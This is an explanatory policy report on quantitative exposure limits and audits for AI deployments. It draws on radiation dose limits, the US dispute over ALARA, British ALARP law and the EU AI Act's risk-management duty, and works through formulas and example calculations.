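# Quantitative exposure limits and audits for AI deployments

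## What an exposure limit is and what it would measure in AI

An exposure limit is a ceiling on how much contact people may have with something that can harm them. Factories follow such limits for noise, dust and solvents, as do hospitals and nuclear plants for radiation. An exposure limit for artificial intelligence would cap how widely or heavily people use a system. It could cap the number of driverless cars on a city's streets, the hours a teenager may talk to a chatbot, the number of people with access to a model, the money a software agent may commit on its own, or the computation a company may use to run its models.

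Most AI regulation requires whoever builds or sells a system to test it, document it, and report accidents. An exposure limit leaves the system unchanged and restricts the world's exposure to it. Applying the limit requires a count of that exposure, which someone other than the operator must check through an audit.

### The basic terms

British rules on noise at work illustrate nearly every term. A *hazard* is anything that can cause harm, here a loud metal press. *Exposure* is the measured contact with the hazard, and *dose* is the part that gets through. *Exposure Calculations*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), separates the two at the outer boundary of the body, so a pollutant touching that boundary is exposure and the amount that enters is the dose. For noise, the exposure is the sound around the worker, averaged over a day or a week, and the dose is roughly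 what reaches the inner ear through the earmuffs.

*Employers' responsibilities*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists two kinds of noise level, both in decibels weighted for human hearing, or dB(A). The first is a *trigger threshold*, above which work can continue but the employer has extra duties. At an average of 80 dB(A) the employer must assess the risk and train the workers, and at 85 dB(A) the employer must provide hearing protection. The second is an *exposure limit*, which no worker's exposure may exceed. It is set at 87 dB(A), taking account of any hearing protection. Employers also have a duty of *optimisation* below the limit, so the owner of a factory at 84 dB(A) must still quieten its machinery where the cost is reasonable. This duty is called ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") in radiation protection and ALARP ("as low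 as reasonably practicable") in British safety law. In an *audit*, an outside inspector reads the noise records and checks the noise level with a second meter.

The same terms apply to a companion chatbot for teenagers, here with invented numbers. The hazard is a chatbot that encourages self-harm or fosters dependence. Exposure is hours of conversation per day. Dose is harder to define, because an hour of algebra homework and an hour of confiding about loneliness are equal exposure but probably affect the teenager quite differently. A trigger threshold might require the company to show a warning after one hour, and a limit might require it to end the session after two. Optimisation would require it to drop the notifications that draw users back, even for those who never reach two hours. An outside auditor would compare the company's logs with records from a sample of users' phones.

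"Audit" has a broader sense in AI policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information, including how a company allocates its computing power. The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice. The highest, which nobody can yet deliver, would allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company. A count of users is easier to check than a claim that a model is safe, but below the upper levels the auditor still relies on records that the company supplies.

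### What a cap changes

The basic relation is a product of three factors:

expected harm = amount of exposure × probability of harm per unit of exposure × severity of the harm

Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis drives 2 million miles a month, causes one injury collision per million miles, and does $50,000 of damage per collision. The expected harm is 2 × $50,000 = $100,000 a month. A cap of 1 million miles a month would cut this to $50,000. The cap reduces only the number of miles driven, so each remaining mile is as dangerous as before. Better software would lower the collision rate, and slower driving would lower the damage per collision.

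The sum leaves out what people do instead. If they drive the missing million miles themselves and have three such collisions, they add $150,000. The total is then $200,000, double the figure without the cap. A cap reduces harm overall only if the substitute is safer than the system it replaces, or if people do less of the activity.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. They estimated how often chatbots responded badly to US users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, either by encouraging such thoughts or by failing to discourage them. They estimated about 4 million of these conversations and 2.4 million bad responses in 2024, and about 12 million conversations and 4 million bad responses in 2025. The share of bad responses fell from 60% to a third, but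 their number rose by two thirds because exposure tripled.

At the 2025 rate of bad responses, capping conversations at the 2024 level would have reduced their number from 4 million to about 1.3 million. It would also have prevented 8 million conversations in which people sought help, more than 5 million of which went acceptably by the same estimate.

These figures are rough because they rest on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have such conversations, and on OpenAI's own grading of its models' answers, which Mengesha and colleagues extended to every other chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues give 59% weight to exposure having risen while harm per use fell, 10% to both having risen, and the remaining 31% to no verdict. The estimate also counts bad responses rather than injuries, so it doesn't measure severity.

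### What could be counted, and who holds the count

| Quantity | Who holds the count | What an outsider could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles or miles | The fleet operator, from vehicle logs | Permits and registrations for vehicles; little for miles |
| Hours of conversation | The chatbot company | Screen-time records on users' devices |
| Users | The company offering the service | Surveys and web-traffic estimates |
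| Value committed by agents | Whoever runs the agent | Records of the bank, card network or exchange |
| Running compute | The model's operator and its cloud provider | Each other's records, if they are separate firms |

In every row, the operator, or whoever runs the agent, keeps the main record. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with pollution and medicines, where governments require companies to report and researchers get independent access. AI companies control the data needed to study their products. Surveys fill part of the gap. In a survey of 1,163 US adults, 57% said they used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Such a survey can show that a user count is badly wrong, but it measures hours of use much less reliably because people misjudge their own use of digital services.

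Money is probably the easiest quantity to check, because a payment normally passes through a second institution that keeps its own books. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud providers could track heavy use of compute for running models, since companies run their closed models in the cloud. The paper concedes that this would be more intrusive than watching for big training runs, because somebody would have to learn what the computation was for. Use of open-weight models, which anyone may download, may go uncounted, because nobody logs the users, hours or computation when a person runs one on a home computer.

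Choosing a unit of exposure is a separate problem. If the unit is hours, no single company can see the total for a teenager who uses three chatbots. Hours are also only a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for whatever does the harm. Radiation protection also relies on proxies. *Radiation protection at CERN* (2013) explains that legal limits apply to quantities that physicists can calculate but not measure, so monitoring uses measurable quantities designed to give conservative estimates. No one can guarantee that hours spent with a chatbot give a conservative estimate of harm, since they may overstate it for one user and understate it for another.

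### Limits on use and thresholds on models

The best-known numbers in AI law are trigger thresholds on training. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and adds duties, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A capability threshold works similarly: if tests show that a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, the developer must add stronger safeguards. Neither threshold limits how widely people may use the model. A model that serves a thousand researchers and one that serves half a billion consumers can fall on the same side of both thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute thresholds and finds that all of them attach duties to training and none to running a model.

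Thresholds and limits share a weakness in measurement. The EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none has set up an independent technical check.

Running compute measures more than exposure. An increase can mean more users, which is exposure in the ordinary sense, but it can also mean a stronger system for the same user, because many models perform better when they compute for longer before answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below a training threshold could match one above it this way. A cap on running compute may therefore change the probability and severity of harm as well as the amount of exposure, whereas a cap on taxis changes only the amount of exposure.

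### The comparison with chemicals and radiation

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, a 2026 Substack essay, uses the history of PFAS, a family of very persistent industrial chemicals, to argue for treating AI as something people can have too much of. Around 1961, toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont linked low doses of the chemicals to enlarged livers in rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and by the time public research caught up, the chemicals were in food packaging, water and blood.

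The essay expects some AI harms to follow the same course. They would build up from small contacts, strike only some of the people exposed, and leave no way of telling which individuals owed their injury to the exposure. Its example is hiring. An automated rejection is easy to see, whereas a ranking system that places certain candidates slightly lower every time can do as much damage over the years and hardly shows in any one decision. If that is right, testing each system for acute failures before release will miss part of the harm, and somebody has to keep track of the total. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, draws a related parallel with synthetic plastics in *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?*

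Comparing AI exposure limits to radiation dose limits is different from the more familiar comparison between AI governance and nuclear weapons control. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the weapons comparison, partly because AI has no scarce ingredient like plutonium and partly because its strategic value is a matter of degree. The point about degree doesn't count against dose limits, which are meant for things that vary by degree. The lack of a scarce ingredient does to some extent, because a regulator who cannot control who has a model will struggle to count its use.

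The essay itself lists further differences between AI and hazards such as radiation and solvents. The physics of radiation does not change, but developers keep releasing new models, and a small change to a model can alter how safe it is. Restricting a system that produces text also restricts expression, which limits on solvents do not.

In *The silent accumulation*, Šucha (2026) tries to make the comparison measurable by describing AI exposure in terms of frequency, duration, intensity, the number of different systems, and the person's age. He distinguishes three ways exposures could combine, each of which would require a different cap. If effects add up, each hour removed reduces harm by the same amount. If harm begins only at a critical level, a cap just below that level prevents all of it, and a stricter cap only takes away useful hours. If systems amplify one another's effects, a cap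 on any single product leaves much of the harm unaddressed.

### The missing dose-response relationship

Nobody knows which of the three is true, and this is the most obvious problem with exposure limits for AI. A *dose-response relationship* connects the amount of exposure to the amount of harm, and no one has established one for most AI harms. Šucha acknowledges that his proposed pathways still need causal evidence, and that much of the research on attention is correlational, with small to moderate effects. Parikh and colleagues know of no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes. They suspect that harm does not rise steadily with use, and that moderate use may help people while extreme use hurts them. If so, a cap based on the average user could take away benefits from many people to protect a few.

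Unlike a chemical, a chatbot adapts to each user and changes with every update, so an hour of use in January is not equivalent to an hour in June. People are also exposed to AI without choosing to be, for example when an insurer's algorithm decides their claim. Borrowing terms from air pollution research, Parikh and colleagues call this *ambient* exposure, as opposed to *personal* exposure through direct use. A limit on hours with a chatbot would not cover ambient exposure.

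Regulators have set limits before without a settled dose-response curve, and the results were disputed. The Delaney Clause of 1958 barred American food additives shown to cause cancer in people or animals at any dose, in effect a limit of zero. When the Food and Drug Administration banned sweeteners based on rat studies, critics called the doses unrealistic. According to the essay on forever chemicals, federal agencies drew wildly different risk estimates from the same data through the 1970s. Radiation regulators instead assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. Such an assumption can change a risk estimate by orders of magnitude, so it largely determines the limit.

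Road collisions are an exception, since operators and police can count crashes per mile. The dose idea is harder to apply to misuse of a dangerous model. One capable attacker can matter more than a million ordinary users, so the question becomes who gets access.

Very little literature applies dose limits directly to AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) includes the terms ALARA and ALARP. Šucha and, separately, Parikh and colleagues borrow the measurement of exposure, but neither work proposes a maximum. Much of the evidence on how such limits work therefore comes from rules that lawmakers and regulators wrote for other purposes, such as road safety, the protection of minors and orderly financial markets.

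## Radiation protection: dose limits and the duty to go below them

Ionising radiation, which includes X-rays and the emissions of radioactive material, carries enough energy to damage DNA. Hospitals, power plants, laboratories and factories all expose people to it. Most countries base their exposure rules on the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists with no legal power. National regulators decide how much of the ICRP's recommendations to adopt, and sometimes do so many years later. American rules are still based mostly on the recommendations from 1977.

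### Three principles

The ICRP's system has three principles. *Justification* means that a decision to expose people must do more good than harm. *Limitation* means that no person's dose from regulated activities may exceed a fixed limit. *Optimisation* is the duty to go below that limit by keeping the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), given economic and social factors.

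Each principle rules out cases that the other two would allow. A nuclear plant may do more good than harm overall but still expose a few welders to a dangerous dose, which the dose limit forbids. The plant may keep every welder just under the limit when a cheap lead screen would halve their doses, and optimisation requires the screen. A toymaker who put radioactive paint on dolls might meet the limit and keep the dose as low as the paint allowed, but justification rules out the dolls because the children would gain nothing worth any dose.

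The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* explains that different parties are also responsible for each principle. In the United States, legislation and the licensing process determine whether an activity is justified. The NRC sets and enforces the limits, and the licensee, meaning the hospital, plant or company that holds the licence, is responsible for optimisation. Dose limits do not apply to a patient's own treatment, because a cap could stop a radiotherapist from giving enough radiation to kill a tumour, but the doctor must still justify and optimise the dose.

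### The limits

Scientists express doses to people in sieverts. American regulators mostly use an older unit, the rem, which equals 10 millisieverts (mSv).

| | ICRP recommendation | US limit |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any one year | 5 rem (50 mSv) a year |
| Members of the public | 1 mSv a year | 0.1 rem (1 mSv) a year |

US rules allow a worker to receive 50 mSv every year, two and a half times the limit the ICRP recommends for the average annual dose. Both systems set the same dose limit for the public.

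When the NRC last overhauled its rules, in 1991, it set the worker limit so that, for someone exposed at that limit, the risk of dying from a cancer caused by the work would roughly match the risk of death in industries without radiation. The limit therefore reflects a judgement about how much risk a job may carry, not a finding that the dose is harmless. At about the same time, the ICRP cut its recommended limit for workers from 50 mSv a year to the present average of 20. The NRC declined to follow, and in 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff proposal to begin work toward a lower limit.

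### Measuring what nobody can measure

The limits apply to *effective dose*, a calculated quantity that combines all of a person's exposure into one figure:

effective dose = sum over all organs of (energy absorbed per kilogram × radiation weight × organ weight)

The radiation weight reflects how damaging each type of radiation is, and the organ weight reflects how much harm to that organ adds to the person's overall risk. Alpha particles, which do dense local damage, have a radiation weight of 20, and gamma rays have a weight of 1. The lungs have an organ weight of 0.12. Suppose a worker breathes in dust whose alpha particles deposit 1 milligray (a thousandth of a joule per kilogram) in the lungs. The effective dose is 1 × 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 mSv. Gamma rays would have to deposit 20 milligray in the lungs to give the same effective dose.

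Workers wear a badge on the chest because detectors can't be placed in every organ of a living person. Laboratories calibrate the badge to show the dose 10 millimetres deep in soft tissue at that spot. This reading is a proxy for the effective dose, and is usually equal to or above it when radiation arrives from the front. The proxy's failures are well understood. It can be too low if the worker's back is to the source, and it misses inhaled dust almost entirely, so employers use air samples, urine tests or body scanners for that.

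American employers must train anyone likely to receive more than 0.1 rem in a year, and monitor anyone likely to receive more than 0.5 rem, a tenth of the limit. A laboratory reads the workers' radiation badges, the employer keeps the results, and NRC inspectors can examine them. If a worker's dose exceeds the limit, the employer must report it, and the NRC can fine the employer or suspend its licence.

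This audit is only partly independent. The employer pays the laboratory, although the laboratory must be accredited. A reading also can't show whether the worker left the badge in a locker during the month's highest-exposure job. Workers need an accurate figure to protect their health, but those close to the limit also have a reason to want a low one, because they must stop working with radiation for the rest of the year if they reach the limit.

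Because members of the public don't wear radiation badges, plants measure what they release into air and water, then calculate the dose to a hypothetical person who lives close by and eats local food. They choose every assumption to make the calculated dose high, so most real neighbours receive less. When the EPA studied air emissions from 412 facilities, it found most gave a calculated dose of no more than 0.001 rem a year, and none gave more than 0.01.

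### The linear no-threshold model

Very high doses of radiation kill enough cells to burn the skin. Burns do not happen below a certain dose, so a limit under that dose prevents them completely. Cancer seems different because a larger dose makes it more likely but not more severe, and nobody has established a dose below which the added risk disappears.

The *linear no-threshold model* assumes that the added risk is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero. With a coefficient that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes as widely accepted and probably conservative, it becomes:

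added risk of fatal cancer = 0.0005 × dose in rem

A person who received the public limit of 0.1 rem every year for 70 years would accumulate 7 rem, for an added risk of 0.35%. Even without this exposure, about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. A worker who received 5 rem every year for 40 years would accumulate 200 rem, for an added risk of 10%. At the ICRP's average limit of 2 rem a year, the added risk would be 4%.

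Hardly any workers come near those totals. *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public* (Wagner, Kanter and colleagues, 2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, reports that only 22% of monitored staff at Energy Department sites had a measurable dose in 2023. Those staff averaged 0.05 rem, and 40 years at that annual dose would add 0.1%. At commercial reactors in 2022, 58% of monitored workers had no measurable dose and nobody exceeded 3 rem.

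Under the linear model, every dose carries some risk, so a limit marks the highest risk that regulators will accept, not a boundary between safe and dangerous doses. If the limit were the only rule, an employer with a worker at 4.9 rem would have no legal reason to buy even a very cheap screen. But a duty simply to reduce doses would continue down to zero, so ALARA requires only reductions that are "reasonably" achievable.

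The evidence for the model is good at high doses and weak at low ones. Among survivors of the atomic bombs, the risk of solid cancer is proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, ordinary variation in cancer rates hides any effect. Suppose 10,000 people each receive 1 rem. The model predicts 5 extra cancer deaths on top of about 2,000, but chance alone would commonly move that total up or down by 40. At 10 rem each, it predicts 50 extra deaths, which is only slightly more than the variation from chance.

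Wagner and colleagues point out that studies have generally found no statistically significant harm below 10 rem when people receive the dose slowly. They add that research in places with high natural radiation, such as Kerala in India and Ramsar in Iran, has not shown a conclusive rise in cancer. But a study of modest size would find nothing significant even if the linear model were true, so these results are weaker evidence against it than they first seem. The biological evidence is probably a better argument against the linear model. Cells repair DNA, and the repair may work well enough at low doses to make the true risk smaller than a straight line implies.

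The NRC accepts that point but has kept the model. In 2021 it rejected three petitions to abandon the model from petitioners who argued partly that small doses are good for people. In 2026 it again found no alternative with enough scientific support to use as a basis for regulation. It also cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold for cancer is no higher than 1 rem.

### Deciding how far to go

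The linear model has a convenient consequence, which is that doses to different people add up. If 1,000 people receive 1 rem each, it predicts the same half a death as 100 people receiving 10 rem each. The total, called the *collective dose* and measured in person-rem, is therefore enough to estimate the expected harm. Optimisation then becomes a cost-benefit rule. The employer chooses the level of protection that makes this sum as small as possible:

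cost of protection + (money value of one person-rem × collective dose)

The NRC's value is $5,200 per person-rem, in 2014 dollars. The agency calculated it by multiplying the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, by the risk of fatal cancer per rem. With the coefficient above, this equals about $10 million for each death avoided.

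Suppose 40 workers have to replace a contaminated valve and would receive 0.5 rem each, or 20 person-rem in all. The plant could rehearse the job on a clean copy of the valve to speed up the work, add temporary shielding, and rent a robot for the worst part. The costs and doses here are invented.

| Protection | Cost | Collective dose | Value of the dose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 20 person-rem | $104,000 | $104,000 |
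| Rehearsal | $8,000 | 16 person-rem | $83,200 | $91,200 |
| Rehearsal and shielding | $32,000 | 8 person-rem | $41,600 | $73,600 |
| Rehearsal, shielding and robot | $82,000 | 3 person-rem | $15,600 | $97,600 |

The plant should rehearse the work and install the shielding, but do without the robot. The shielding avoids 8 person-rem for $24,000, or $3,000 per person-rem, which is below the $5,200 threshold. The robot would avoid another 5 person-rem for $50,000, or $10,000 per person-rem, which is above it.

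The answer depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a person-rem. A plant that valued it at $15,000 would hire the robot. According to the NRC, many licensees use their own values, which differ widely and are generally well above $5,200.

The rule also doesn't depend on who receives the dose. Eight person-rem comes to $73,600 whether 40 workers receive 0.2 rem each or one specialist receives all 8 rem. Only the dose limit prevents the plant from giving the whole dose to the specialist.

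### The American dispute over ALARA

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and ALARA. It also directed the agency to consider "determinate" limits, fixed numbers that would carry no further duty to reduce doses below them. The order aims to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

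Two months later Wagner and colleagues published their review, which the Energy Department's nuclear energy office had funded. They recommended keeping the 5 rem limit for workers and abolishing every ALARA requirement below it. They also recommended raising the public limit from 0.1 to 0.5 rem a year, and suggested that regulators might later consider 10 rem for workers. The Energy Department has since stopped using ALARA at its own sites.

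The NRC's proposed rule, published on 15 July 2026, would remove ALARA from the regulations but keep the standard dose limits and the linear model. The agency considered determinate limits for cancer but rejected them because they would need a known threshold, and scientists haven't found one. The proposal would replace ALARA with a "graded approach to dose management", a series of trigger thresholds leading up to the limit. Its two examples below the worker limit are the existing duties to train workers at 0.1 rem and monitor them at 0.5 rem. Employers could use the $5,200 test to decide on further protection, and could lawfully skip any measure that failed it.

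Some numbers related to the limits would change. A new "planned occupational dose limit extension" would let a worker receive 10 rem in a single year, provided the total over five years stayed within 25 rem. The ICRP recommends no more than 5 rem in one year and 10 over five. Existing rules permit special exposures above the annual limit, but with more paperwork. The dose level that constrains a facility's radioactive emissions would rise from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year. The NRC calculates that 70 years at the new level would add a fatal cancer risk of about 9 in 10,000, compared with 3.5 in 10,000 at the current level.

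The proposal would also loosen reporting requirements. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq (2026), licensees would have to report an unplanned dose above the annual worker limit only if the worker's five-year total also passed 25 rem. They could also note that a worker had received a very small dose without recording the amount.

#### The case for dropping it

The complaint against ALARA is mostly about how employers and inspectors have applied it. When the NRC turned down the petitions in 2021, it described the duty as one of reasonable effort, and it still considers that description correct. But it now argues that, in practice, employers came to feel they had to adopt any available means of cutting a dose, however small the gain, because an inspector might disagree with them about what was reasonable. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding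 radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, calling the result a "moving target" for regulation.

Too much caution can also do harm. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave McDermott the example of a worker who puts on full protective gear and a respirator to avoid a little airborne radioactivity. The gear slows the worker down and may cause heat stress, which could be worse than the dose.

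The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a rule that drivers must stay under 55 miles an hour and also go as slowly as is reasonably achievable. WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* quotes him asking whether that would mean 50, 45 or 25. The comparison helps him less than it seems to, because American states commonly do have such a rule, which requires drivers to go no faster than is reasonable for the conditions, regardless of the posted limit. Drivers accept the vagueness because a fixed limit cannot allow for fog. Nieh's argument is stronger when applied to designers of new reactors, who have to choose the thickness of a wall years before any inspector gives an opinion on it.

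The NRC's draft analysis estimates small savings of $9.53 million a year for the whole industry. Faster design and licensing may bring larger gains, but the NRC has not quantified them.

#### The case against

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, fears that companies will lose their incentive to keep up the practices that have kept doses low. The NRC replies that work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive, so plants will keep doses low anyway. The industry's trade association has given similar assurances. This argument has some merit, and the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) points out that ALARA may also appear in a company's licence conditions, contracts and internal procedures, and in state law. Doses at existing plants will therefore probably not jump. New reactors are a greater worry, because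 a designer who needs only to meet the limit may leave out shielding that would be hard to add later.

The worker limit is the weakest point in the proposal. According to McDermott, the NRC earlier decided against lowering the limit from 5 rem to the ICRP's 2 rem because workers were already receiving less than 2 rem and a change would be costly. Their doses were that low at least partly because of ALARA. Removing the ALARA duty would remove much of the reason for keeping the limit at 5 rem, and Higley said that the United States may then need to adopt the international figure.

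Keeping the linear model is in tension with dropping the duty that follows from it. The NRC resolves this by holding that doses under the limit are already safe enough in law, and that further reductions serve only to keep a margin below the limit. That is a coherent legal position, but under the linear model those reductions would still prevent some cancers. Wagner and colleagues are more consistent, since they doubt the harm itself, although the evidence for their doubt is weaker.

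The NRC could have kept ALARA and written the $5,200 test into it as the definition of "reasonable". Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, told McDermott she had expected a clarification of that kind, though she could be persuaded that the graded approach will work as well. The NRC argues that a clarification would not last, because the old habits would return if the term stayed.

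The rule is not yet final, so ALARA still binds the NRC's licensees. Comments closed on 31 August 2026. The agency once planned to finish the rule on 23 November 2026, which an NRC meeting notice gives as the executive order's deadline for final rules. As of 1 September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which compiles the agency's own dates, listed 17 February 2027 as the expected date for the final rule.

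### What makes the limits workable

Both sides in this dispute accept that regulators can count radiation doses and enforce a ceiling on them. This is possible partly because doses have a common unit. Before 1977 the ICRP's system treated radiation from outside the body separately from radioactive material inside it, with a maximum concentration for each substance. Effective dose put both on one scale, so a worker's exposure to gamma rays and inhaled dust now counts against the same limit. The scale has stayed in use through several revisions of its weights, and the ICRP advises adding doses calculated with earlier weights to new ones without correcting them.

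The badge matters because it ties the dose to a person rather than a workplace. When a contractor moves between plants, the new employer must find out what dose the contractor has already received that year, so that the yearly total carries over.

The dose-response model is useful even though it may be wrong at low doses. It gives employers and regulators an agreed way to convert dose into harm, which they need to set a dollar value on a person-rem or to judge that a robot costs too much for the dose it would prevent. If the true slope is shallower, employers have overspent on protection, and the NRC can correct that by lowering its dollar value per person-rem.

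Finally, almost every strong source of radiation has a licensed owner, so the NRC knows whom to inspect and can take the licence away. The limits apply only to licensees. The average American receives 0.62 rem a year, more than six times the public limit, nearly all of it from medical scans and natural sources such as the radon gas that seeps into houses. The public limit does not apply to these sources.

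## Reducing risk as far as is reasonable: British safety law and the EU AI Act

British law applies an optimisation duty to almost every hazard at work, including many that have no exposure limit. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". This duty is known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), and Britain's nuclear regulator considers it broadly equivalent to ALARA.

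### Gross disproportion

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a Court of Appeal case of 1949. The side of an underground road had collapsed and killed a miner, and the Board argued that it could not afford to prop up every road in its mines. Lord Justice Asquith said that an employer must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The law excuses the employer only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The employer has to prove this, and the Board failed to.

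As a formula, an employer must adopt a safeguard unless:

cost of the safeguard > disproportion factor × money value of the harm avoided

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis uses a disproportion factor of 1, as does the American test of $5,200 per person-rem. "Gross" disproportion means a factor above 1, so British employers must sometimes spend more on a safeguard than the monetary value of the harm it prevents.

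### The three bands

The formula has no upper limit on risk. If every safeguard cost far too much, an employer could expose workers to a very high risk and still pass. HSE therefore combines the duty with three bands of risk, which it developed for nuclear power stations and extended to all industries in its 2001 guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The boundaries between the bands are defined by one person's yearly risk of death.

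| Band | Workers | Members of the public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefit |
| Tolerable | Between the two boundaries | Between the two boundaries | Continue only if the risk is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | The duty still applies, but inspectors will not press for more |

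The duty is law, but the bands are only HSE's policy for applying it. The bands limit risk, which a regulator can't measure directly. To convert them into exposure limits, it needs a dose-response relationship, which exists for radiation. At the usual coefficient for fatal cancer, 5% per sievert, Britain's legal limit of 20 mSv a year for workers carries a risk of 1 in 1,000. The public limit of 1 mSv carries a risk of 1 in 20,000, and a dose of 0.02 mSv carries a risk of one in a million.

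### Whether a safeguard must be bought

Suppose 50 people work in a warehouse with automated forklifts, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of dying in a collision. That risk is in the tolerable band, and over ten years it amounts to 0.1 expected deaths across the group. The company could halve the risk for those ten years by fitting better sensors, then remove the other half by building separate walkways. Each step would avoid 0.05 deaths, which is worth £100,000 at £2 million per death avoided, roughly the value in British government appraisals. The other figures are invented, and the example ignores injuries.

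| Safeguard | Cost | Value of deaths avoided | Cost ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | £300,000 | £100,000 | 3 |
| Walkways, after the sensors | £1,200,000 | £100,000 | 12 |

With a factor of 1, the company could refuse both. No statute sets the factor. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reports that the nuclear industry's working practice is to use a factor of 10 at the top of the tolerable band and 1 at the bottom. A risk of 1 in 5,000 is close to the top of the band for workers, so the factor should be well above 3, and the company must buy the sensors. It can refuse the walkways, which would fail the test even at a factor of 10.

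If the workers' risk were 1 in 500 instead, it would be in the unacceptable band, and the company would have to reduce it or close the warehouse, however much the walkways cost.

Few employers do this calculation. Most follow "relevant good practice", the established standards and methods for their kind of work, which HSE generally accepts as the starting point. Even in the nuclear industry, which calculates accident probabilities in great detail, Fingleton found that a large majority of ALARP assessments rely on qualitative arguments.

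### The complaint about "as low as"

John Fingleton, an economist, led a taskforce that the British government set up in 2025 to find out why nuclear projects had become so slow and expensive. In his review, he complains that companies and regulators applying the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" have concentrated on "as low as" and neglected "reasonably practicable". Two of his examples come from the British assessment of a Japanese-designed reactor. The designers added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Some inspectors also objected to the position of the spent fuel pool, citing a rule from a British plant with a fundamentally different design. One of the alternatives they raised needed a 230-metre ramp structure. The regulator eventually accepted the original position, after much delay and expense.

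The review gives no references for these cases, so readers cannot check whether the inspectors had better reasons than the ones it reports. But its explanation is plausible. A company that expects an argument with its regulator to cost more than an extra safeguard will buy the safeguard. The next company's inspector may then treat that safeguard as good practice, and the standard rises although the risk has not changed. In 2006 the nuclear regulator lowered several of its dose targets because doses in the industry had fallen, and acknowledged that its risk estimates had barely changed.

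Fingleton is less convincing on the target for people living near a nuclear site, which is 0.02 mSv a year. He calls it overly conservative because the average person in Britain receives more than a hundred times as much, nearly all of it from natural sources and medicine. That comparison doesn't establish how much extra risk a company may impose on its neighbours. The target follows from the one-in-a-million boundary and the linear no-threshold model, so anyone who rejects the target must reject the boundary or the model. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), its response to the review, also calls the target overly conservative. Yet it promises to keep both the linear model and HSE's framework, which gives its expert panel little scope to change the target unless nuclear sites get a different boundary.

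The status of gross disproportion is also uncertain. In a 2011 Supreme Court case, Lord Mance called the phrase "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that asks only for what is reasonably practicable, and lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding. Fingleton wants to replace the test with plain proportionality, which would take account of the hazard, the number of people at risk, the cost, and whether the safeguard would prevent a desirable activity. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) points out that this change would matter far beyond the nuclear industry. Under Fingleton's test, the company in the warehouse example might no longer have to buy the sensors.

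The government has instead promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation by the end of 2026. In *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, Wangmo (2026) reported at the end of September that the government was more than 90 days late with some related clarifications, including definitions of risk.

### The AI Act's test for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty but gives no figure for acceptable risk. The duty applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, grades exams, scores credit or helps to run a power grid. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to identify the risks, adopt measures against them, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

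Lawmakers argued over how far providers must reduce risk. The European Commission's 2021 draft required them to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called this unworkable because a developer can always add another safeguard, and the draft gave no principled reason to stop.

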